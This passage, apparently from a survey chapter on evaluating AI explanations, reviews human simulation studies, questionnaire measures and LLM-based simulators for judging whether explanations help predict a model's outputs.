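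The 173 participants in that study guessed whether the model would call a review genuine or fake, then had up to three minutes to edit the review. They aimed to lower the model's confidence in its original answer and, ideally, to reverse that answer. They could rephrase the text or change irrelevant details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but had to preserve the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. They received 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each reversal. They practised on 20 reviews and took the test on ten, without explanations.

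The table shows how each type of explanation changed the results for the language model BERT, compared with a group that saw no explanation. All figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Integrated gradients, like LIME, scores the words in a single review. The last two rows use a simpler model trained to imitate BERT.

| Explanation seen in training | Correct guesses | Confidence removed in the test | Answers reversed in the test |
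|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| Integrated gradients | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | 1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) | 1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| Imitation model's word weights | 3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | 5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) | 7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| Word weights and a list of its top words | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | **14.3 (8.7 to 19.9)** | **18.7 (10.8 to 26.6)** |

(The first interval for integrated gradients is lopsided, unlike the others, and probably contains a misprint.)

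Editors who had seen the list of top words reduced BERT's confidence by far the most, an average of 23.6 points compared with 9.2 in the group without explanations. But they guessed BERT's answers correctly only 55.7% of the time, the lowest score of the five BERT groups. The guessing task alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer this explanation.

The study also included a logistic regression model, for which the evidence is weaker. Seeing the model's word weights in training helped people lower its confidence by an estimated 2.9 points more in the test. The paper's text describes this as significant at the 5% level, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0, and the paper's table marks the effect as significant only at the 10% level.

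Arora and colleagues argue that asking participants to edit a review can detect partial knowledge of the model. Suppose BERT is 97% confident that a review is fake. One participant knows that the words "my" and "family" raise this confidence and removes them, which lowers it to 80%. Another changes the punctuation and lowers it only to 96%. Neither edit reverses the model's answer, and both participants may have predicted that answer wrongly, because it depends on all the words in the review and they know the effect of two at most. Only the change in confidence shows that the first participant has learned something about the model.

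This is an advantage of a continuous score, but it doesn't explain the main result. Whether an edit reverses the answer is also a yes-or-no outcome, yet it showed the benefit of the word list almost as clearly as confidence did, with an estimated effect of 4.6 standard errors compared with 5.0. The change of task therefore mattered more than the change of scale. An editor can apply the few things they know to every review, while a guesser has to weigh up whatever words the review contains. The scale did help for the logistic regression, where the effect was 1.8 standard errors for confidence and 0.9 for reversals.

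The successful participants may just have remembered some of the 40 words on the list. In the test, about 18% of their insertions and 17% of their deletions included one of these words. That is shallow knowledge of BERT, but it is what somebody trying to get a fake review past the detector would want. An explanation can therefore be useful for some purposes without enabling people to predict the model's output. Prediction is more plausibly a minimal requirement when people need to know what the model will do with a case they can't change.

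### Asking people whether they understand

Questionnaires are much easier to run than simulation tests, and researchers still use them to evaluate explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 participants. Ratings like these could replace a simulation test only if they closely matched how well people can predict the model's output.

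Hase and Bansal used their counterfactual test to check whether people can tell which explanations are useful. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them the reasons for the model's output, and then predicted the output for an edited input. If people can tell, they should predict better after the explanations they rate highly.

For film reviews (640 responses), a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. For income records (515 responses), the range was −2.6 to 5.3. People use rating scales differently, so the researchers also compared each rating with that person's own average. For film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above the person's average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and 12.2 points.

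Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but they rightly add that this doesn't show there is no relationship. At the top of the first range, accuracy would rise by about 30 points between ratings of 1 and 7, which would make ratings very useful. At the bottom, accuracy would fall as ratings rose.

Ratings might also be more useful for ranking types of explanation than for identifying good individual explanations. Across the ten combinations of dataset and explanation, the published average ratings have a correlation of about 0.6 with the gains in accuracy. LIME on income records had both the highest rating and the largest gain, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.4. The composite explanation had the second-highest rating on income records but a gain of only 0.3 points. Because there are only ten pairs of numbers, all of them uncertain, this result only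 justifies checking again with more data.

Baer and colleagues asked their 200 participants to rate five statements about the quality of the explanations. The ratings correlated with simulation accuracy only in the group whose overlays were fully correct. This could be a serious defect in the questionnaire, since people who need explanations usually can't check whether they are correct. But in the two groups with the least accurate overlays, the correlation may be missing because hardly anyone could predict the AI. If everyone had guessed at random, accuracy over 20 trials would have varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the observed standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.125. Nearly all the differences between people in those groups could therefore be luck, so the ratings could not be expected to correlate with them.

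Ratings and tests sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, 271 people answered six test questions and rated two statements, including "I can predict how the model will behave." The rule the system used to combine the group's preferences affected both the test scores and the ratings, but explanations improved neither.

A rating can be misleading without a comparison. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs, in most conditions with a model's help. Some participants also saw a map of the pixels that had supposedly influenced the model, and rated whether the map was reasonable and easy to understand. Genuine maps scored 5.37 out of 7, maps from a model that had learned to use irrelevant backgrounds scored 5.05, and random maps unrelated to the face scored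 4.71.

The ratings put the maps in the right order, so they contain some information. But a researcher who had tested only the random maps would have seen a score above the midpoint and might have thought the maps fairly good. The behavioural measures in this study were no more sensitive than the ratings. The type of map had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how far their answers deviated from the model's, which Chu and colleagues call trust.

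People's confidence is also an unreliable substitute for a test. In the first apartment experiment, participants were 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they didn't follow the two-feature model any more closely. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised confidence a lot but barely improved accuracy. Confidence may be more useful within a study, for identifying which answers are likely to be guesses. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people who saw the IsoPartFormer explanations had an average confidence of 2.95 out of 4 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong.

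### A questionnaire with simulatability in it

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treated simulatability as part of how explainable people think an AI is. They wrote 30 statements, which 286 participants rated from 1 to 7 after answering common-sense questions with a virtual agent's help. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to rate alike. This left 14 statements in three groups, which they interpreted as transparency, usability and simulatability.

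The simulatability group has five statements, including one about being able to repeat the steps behind the agent's conclusion. Its internal consistency was good, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, where values near 1 mean that people rate the statements very similarly. But a high alpha doesn't mean that the ratings are accurate, because someone who overestimates their ability to predict the agent will probably do so on all five statements.

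Silva and colleagues did not include a simulation test, so nobody knows whether people with high scores could have predicted what the agent would do. One reason to doubt it is that the total score on the full questionnaire had a correlation of 0.56 with trust in the agent but only 0.15 with how accurately people answered the questions. Squaring these correlations shows that the score shares about 31% of its variation with trust and 2% with accuracy. Accuracy isn't a simulation score either, but the questionnaire seems to be much closer to a measure of trust than of performance.

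The second reason is that participants who saw no explanations still gave an average total of 158, on a scale from 30 to 210 with a midpoint of 120. They were rating statements such as "The explanations were useful", and their average was higher than the 145 from people who had seen the agent's probability for each answer. They may have taken the agent's suggestions to be explanations, or tended to give favourable answers.

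The study could not easily have tested simulation, because participants were told that a different agent was advising them on each question, so they had no single model to learn. Researchers could run a better check by giving people one fixed model, testing how well they predict it, and then asking them to rate the five statements. If the ratings matched the test scores, later studies could use the five statements when a full test would be too expensive.

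## Whether language models can replace participants

Many of the human studies, such as Hase and Bansal's, are too small to give conclusive results. An LLM simulator can make thousands of predictions cheaply. It doesn't tire or improve with practice, because each request starts afresh. It can therefore predict the same case with and without an explanation, and the first prediction can't affect the second. Other researchers can also check the result by sending the same prompts to the same simulator, as long as its developer keeps it available.

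None of this helps unless the simulator's scores are informative about people, and the evidence on that is thin.

### Half a million predictions for seven dollars

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used simulators to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal calculations in terms of recognisable ideas. A classifier that guesses professions from biographies might, for example, have a concept for teeth and dental degrees. Several methods can find such concepts in the numbers the classifier computes. The researchers described each concept by the five words that activate it most strongly, and estimated how much it counts towards each class. The simulator then went through up to three phases:

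1. It received a description of the task and, in some conditions, the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It saw 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, the concepts behind each output. Some prompts skipped this phase.
3. It predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations of them.

The score is simulation accuracy in the last phase. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, as in a balanced test set.

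The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and prompt, with 20 test texts each. The resulting predictions, about 490,000 in total, cost about $7 with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator. Paying three participants in the first apartment experiment cost more than that.

Accuracy on film reviews isn't comparable with accuracy on biographies, so Poché and colleagues ranked the methods using matched comparisons. One method beat another if it had the higher accuracy in at least half of these comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came first, followed by sparse autoencoders (SAE) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. On a smaller set of experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced almost the same order as GPT-4o-mini, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96.

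A vote count ignores the size of each win, so a method that usually wins by one point ranks as high as one that usually wins by 20 points. Another concern is that explanations at first made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, when the prompt contained the real class names. They clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". The paper cites earlier work in which simulators and people tended to support the same conclusions, but states that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank these methods the same way.

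### Predicting the probability of a "Yes"

Mills and colleagues built a benchmark in 2023 that scores a simulator on numerical predictions instead of classes. It covers twelve topics, including hiring decisions, flattery and self-preservation. Each topic has 15 scenarios with five gaps each, and filling the gaps with different phrases produces different yes-or-no questions. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so the simulator can't succeed just by averaging similar cases.

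For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions and the model's probability of answering "Yes" to each. In most conditions it also saw explanations of those ten answers, but never of the test answer. It then predicted the probability for the new question. If y is the model's probability and ŷ is the simulator's prediction, the three scores are

KL divergence = average of [y ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))]

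total variation distance = average of |y − ŷ|

Spearman's ρ = cov(R(y), R(ŷ)) / (σ_R(y) σ_R(ŷ))

where R(y) and R(ŷ) are the ranks of the probabilities within a topic. Total variation distance is simply simulation error for a probability. Spearman's ρ measures only whether the simulator puts the questions in the right order, so a simulator whose predictions were always 20 points too high would still get a perfect 1.

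KL divergence is the main score, and lower is better. It penalizes false certainty much more than simulation error does. If the model's probability is 0.80, predictions of 0.60 and 0.99 are off by similar amounts (0.20 and 0.19), but their KL divergences are 0.09 and 0.43. A simulator that is unsure of the model's probability gets the lowest expected KL divergence by predicting the mean of its beliefs.

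The benchmark tested explanations of two small open models from 2023. The mean KL divergences were:

| What GPT-4 saw besides the model's answers | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b-v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's written rationales | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words picked by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

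None of the explanations reliably helped. Nearly all of the apparent harm from the rationales for the second model comes from one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the score from 0.12 to 0.27.

A null result like this could mean that the explanations were useless or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. To find out, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula that adds up five weighted scores, one for each gap, and converts the total to a probability. Without an explanation, GPT-4 scored 0.54, which was worse than always predicting the average probability (0.41). A vague description of how each gap affects the answer improved this to 0.30, and the actual weights improved it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation when it predicts poorly without one, but this doesn't show that the benchmark would detect a small benefit when GPT-4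 already predicts well.

The researchers also had ten people spend 40 hours each predicting flan-alpaca's answers on five of the topics, with the same examples. Averaged over those topics, no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. The paper treats this agreement as evidence for the benchmark, but the results would also match if both tests were too noisy to detect an effect.

The results differed on hiring decisions, where rationales and lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4's score on this topic was already 0.02 without explanations, so it had almost no room to improve. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, so Mills and colleagues think the benchmark is more likely to miss an explanation that helps people than to credit one that doesn't.

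### Scoring 0.7 without seeing the model

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of the concept experiments using six datasets and four other simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. They also added LIME's word weights and written rationales. The broad ranking stayed the same, with SAE, ICA and a variant of NMF above the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD near the bottom.

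The baselines were the problem. In the simplest one, the simulator saw only a description of the task, the class names and the test text. It scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs.

Since the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, the score is

score = ½(c + w)

where c is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and w is the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Even if the simulator matches every correct output (c = 1), a score of 0.7 requires

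w = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4

The simulator matched at least 40% of the errors of a classifier it had never seen. That minimum assumes it matched every correct output. If it matched only 90% of them, it must have matched 50% of the errors.

To match a classifier's error, the simulator must also give a class that the dataset counts as wrong. Many of these texts are probably ambiguous or doubtfully labelled, so any reasonable reader would make the same "mistake" as the classifier. On IMDB film reviews, by contrast, the simulators gave the true answer almost every time, which implies a score near 0.5 because c is close to 1 and w is close to 0.

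The explanations did little to improve accuracy. Concepts and word weights gave Qwen a statistically significant gain, but it was small compared with the variation between experiments. Gemma and Phi-4 behaved similarly, while Llama did slightly worse with explanations. Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly classify the text themselves and adjust only slightly for the explanation.

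Their best evidence comes from a task with the professions dentist, physician and surgeon. SAE gave a concept that supports "dentist", described by words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while SVD gave one that counts against "dentist", described by words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Average accuracy was 0.712 with either method, although the SAE concept seems far more useful. Gains were clearer for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators were less accurate unaided.

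This doesn't prove that the simulators ignored useful information, since the explanations may have contained little of it. Hase and Bansal's human participants didn't improve on average in the forward test either. A simulator that ignores explanations could therefore show roughly the same average gain as people, but for a different reason.

Another possible cause is the standard prompt, which asked the simulator to classify the text, not to predict what a classifier would do. The bird study in *Keeping Parts Honest* had a similar problem. But scores generally fell when the researchers told the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, so the wording alone can't explain the result.

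Researchers hide the class names to stop simulators from classifying the text themselves. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well by revealing the names. They tested a fake explanation whose concepts were the class names, so the concept for Class_0 might be "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method in all the prompts with hidden names, because a simulator that knows what Class_0 means can classify the text itself.

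This is a form of label leakage, although it reveals what the labels mean and not the output for a particular case. It also casts doubt on the original ranking, which depended heavily on prompts with hidden class names, because a method could rank first if its five words make the class easy to guess. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies the class "dentist" almost as well as the name itself.

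The replication recommends that researchers:

- include more of the model's errors in the test set;
- include a baseline that leaks the labels, which any worthwhile method should beat;
- use several simulators, prefer capable ones and report each one's results separately;
- repeat the experiment enough times for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it learned in training.

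The first recommendation has limits. On a two-class task where the model is wrong on 80% of the test cases, a simulator that always gives the opposite of the true answer will score 80%. The replication also used only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. These are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which may make better use of explanations.

### Do models' own explanations help a simulator?

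Studies of language models that explain themselves disagree about whether simulators benefit. The three 2026 studies below gave simulators different tasks and different information:

| Study | What the simulator sees without the explanation | Gain from written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A record, the model's yes-or-no answer, and a similar record | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | A passage, a question, the model's answer, and another question | 2.8 to 4.5 points if the model wrote the explanation after answering, 18.4 to 24.0 for step-by-step reasoning |
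| *Would this change your answer?* | A whole conversation, including the model's response, and a proposed edit to the prompt | None before training |

The conversations in the last study, from August 2026, came mostly from real users. An investigating model looked for odd behaviour and ran experiments to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the output of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The simulator had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

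This is a harder test of self-explanation. When a model judges whether a patient has heart disease, its explanation can list the facts that matter, and these often apply to the next patient too. But a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names may be unable to identify the names as the cause. Even without an explanation, the simulator in the August study also saw the model's full response, while the one in the study by Mayne and colleagues saw only "yes" or "no", so explanations had less to add in the August study. Model size probably isn't the reason for the disagreement, because explanations from the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't help the August simulators either.

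The benefit varied even among structured records. Mayne and colleagues found an average of 43% of the possible gain on diabetes records but only 6% on dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted the same choice after the researchers swapped the men and women, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve.

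A simple calculation shows how the August study's trained explanations could help weak simulators and hurt strong ones. Suppose a simulator is right in a share b of cases on its own, an explanation points to the right answer in a share r, and the simulator follows the explanation in a randomly chosen share d of cases. Then

gain = d(r − b)

With r = 75% and d = 50%, a simulator whose unaided score b is 65% gains five points from the explanations, and one whose b is 85% loses five. The same explanations would therefore look helpful in a study that used the first simulator and harmful in a study that used the second. People's results would depend on their own b and d, which a researcher can't learn from a simulator.

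Stronger simulators also gained nothing from tools that read a model's internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* gave Opus 4.8 access to three such tools, and none improved its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The tools often described both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

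The June study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared written rationales with feature attributions, which identify the parts of a passage that most influenced an answer. GPT-5-mini predicted how three models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions. Step-by-step reasoning improved its predictions most. Quoting the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, more than a rationale written after the answer, while listing the most influential words made almost no difference. The gain was only about two points when another language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose. DeepSeek-R1, which also predicted the answers of one of the three models, likewise gained most from step-by-step reasoning.

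Much of the benefit of reasoning may come from information about the passage rather than about the model. Both questions came from the same passage, so reasoning about one can answer the other. In one case, the rationale included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to give the office's founding date. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for its own answers, but also by an average of 18.2 points for the other models' answers.

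Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain remained, so most of what helped the simulator was information that another model could supply. The rest of the gain, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points for a model's own explanations, was statistically clear for all five model families. They emphasise this advantage as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves.

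The June study also included a second automated test. The researchers trained a small "student" model to imitate each answering model, with or without its explanations, and checked whether the explanations improved the imitation. The two tests gave similar results for step-by-step reasoning, but their results for the templated attributions were weakly or negatively correlated. Each correlation used only about six pairs of numbers, so this is weak evidence. Still, if two automated tests can disagree about the same explanations, there is no guarantee that either one agrees with people.

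### When the output is free text

A simulator that had to predict a summary word for word would almost always fail. For short answers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* counted exact matches and also gave partial credit with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predicted words that appear in the model's answer and R is the share of the answer's words that appear in the prediction. If the model answers "1263" and the simulator predicts "in 1263", P is 0.5 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.67, although the exact-match score is 0. Word overlap works badly for longer texts, because two summaries can have the same content and few words in common.

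The August study avoided the problem by asking how often one behaviour occurred. A claim that an edit would change the behaviour counted as true if the rate over repeated responses moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by 15 points or less. The researchers excluded changes between those thresholds. This makes the answers reliable, but the score covers only clear-cut effects on one feature of the response.

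Limpijankit and colleagues instead broke each explanation into separate pieces of information, as in their news-summary example. A new input counts as simulatable only if it contains every piece that the explanation says matters. Then

precision = (pieces of the explanation found in the new output) / (all pieces of the explanation)

Suppose that, according to an explanation, summaries include the key event, the date, the people involved, a quotation and the consequences. If the new summary has all five except the quotation, precision is 0.8. This measure extends the precision score of Chen and colleagues from one yes-or-no answer to several pieces of text. For medical advice, the researchers had to separate facts about the patient, which must appear in the input, from suggestions, which should appear in the output.

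Human annotators scored explanations by GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model:

| Task and explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summary, step-by-step | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summary, after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice, step-by-step | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice, after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The high precision for news doesn't show that the explanations were useful. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so a reader could expect that without an explanation, and the study had no baseline without explanations. Precision also doesn't measure what the explanation leaves out. A summary could contain all five expected pieces and a glaring error that nobody would have predicted.

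The medical results are less certain because GPT-4 Turbo also split up the explanations, and it did this correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news. When the researchers had the model write new outputs while following the original explanation, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low scores reflect the model's failure to follow its own explanations. This check shows that annotators could find the pieces when they were present, but not that a reader should have expected all of them for a different patient.

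Language models did fairly well as annotators. On news, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) averaged 0.54 between human annotators and 0.61 between human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo. On medical advice, the averages were 0.74 and 0.65. But the annotators only checked whether a piece of information appeared in a text they could see. A language model may be able to replace people at that task but not at predicting the text.

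### The same answers or the same ranking

A simulator could resemble people by giving the same answers, or by benefiting most from the same explanations. One doesn't guarantee the other. Suppose people and two different simulators each predict 100 yes-or-no outputs with explanation A and 100 with explanation B:

| | People right (A, B) | Simulator right (A, B) | Same answer as people (A, B) | Same explanation ahead |
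|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 70, 75 | 75, 70 | 95%, 95% | No |
| Second simulator | 70, 60 | 70, 60 | 40%, 20% | Yes |

The first simulator almost always gives the same answers as people, but the few exceptions reverse the ranking of explanations. The second is right and wrong on quite different cases from people, yet it would lead a researcher to choose the same explanation as the human results would. A researcher needs agreement on the ranking to select an explanation for users, and agreement on individual answers to find out which outputs will surprise people.

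There is only weak direct evidence that language models give the same answers as people or rank explanations the same way. In Hong and Roth's study, simulators and people gave the same answer only about 57% to 60% of the time. Mills and colleagues came closest to testing the ranking, with 400 hours of human predictions, but they found no clear overall differences between explanations, so there was hardly a ranking to compare. Agreement among GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini models isn't good evidence of agreement with people, because language models may share habits and shortcuts that people don't have. In the 2026 replication, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 gave the same answer in about 85% of cases, and Poché and colleagues suspect that a shortcut explains much of this agreement.

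Another reason to expect different rankings is that a long list of numbers is much less of a burden for a language model than for a human participant. GPT-4 predicted the artificial five-part model best when it had the exact weights, and less well with a rough description. The apartment experiments used a different task and paid participants $2.50, but there, people who could see all eight weights had larger errors than people who couldn't.

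If a simulator predicts better with an explanation, and a baseline rules out leaked labels, the explanation probably contains usable information. The result doesn't show whether people will notice, believe and apply that information. If the simulator doesn't improve, the explanation may be useless, or the simulator may not have needed it. Researchers can make the second possibility less likely by choosing cases that the simulator can't already predict. They can then use the results to decide which explanations to test on people first.
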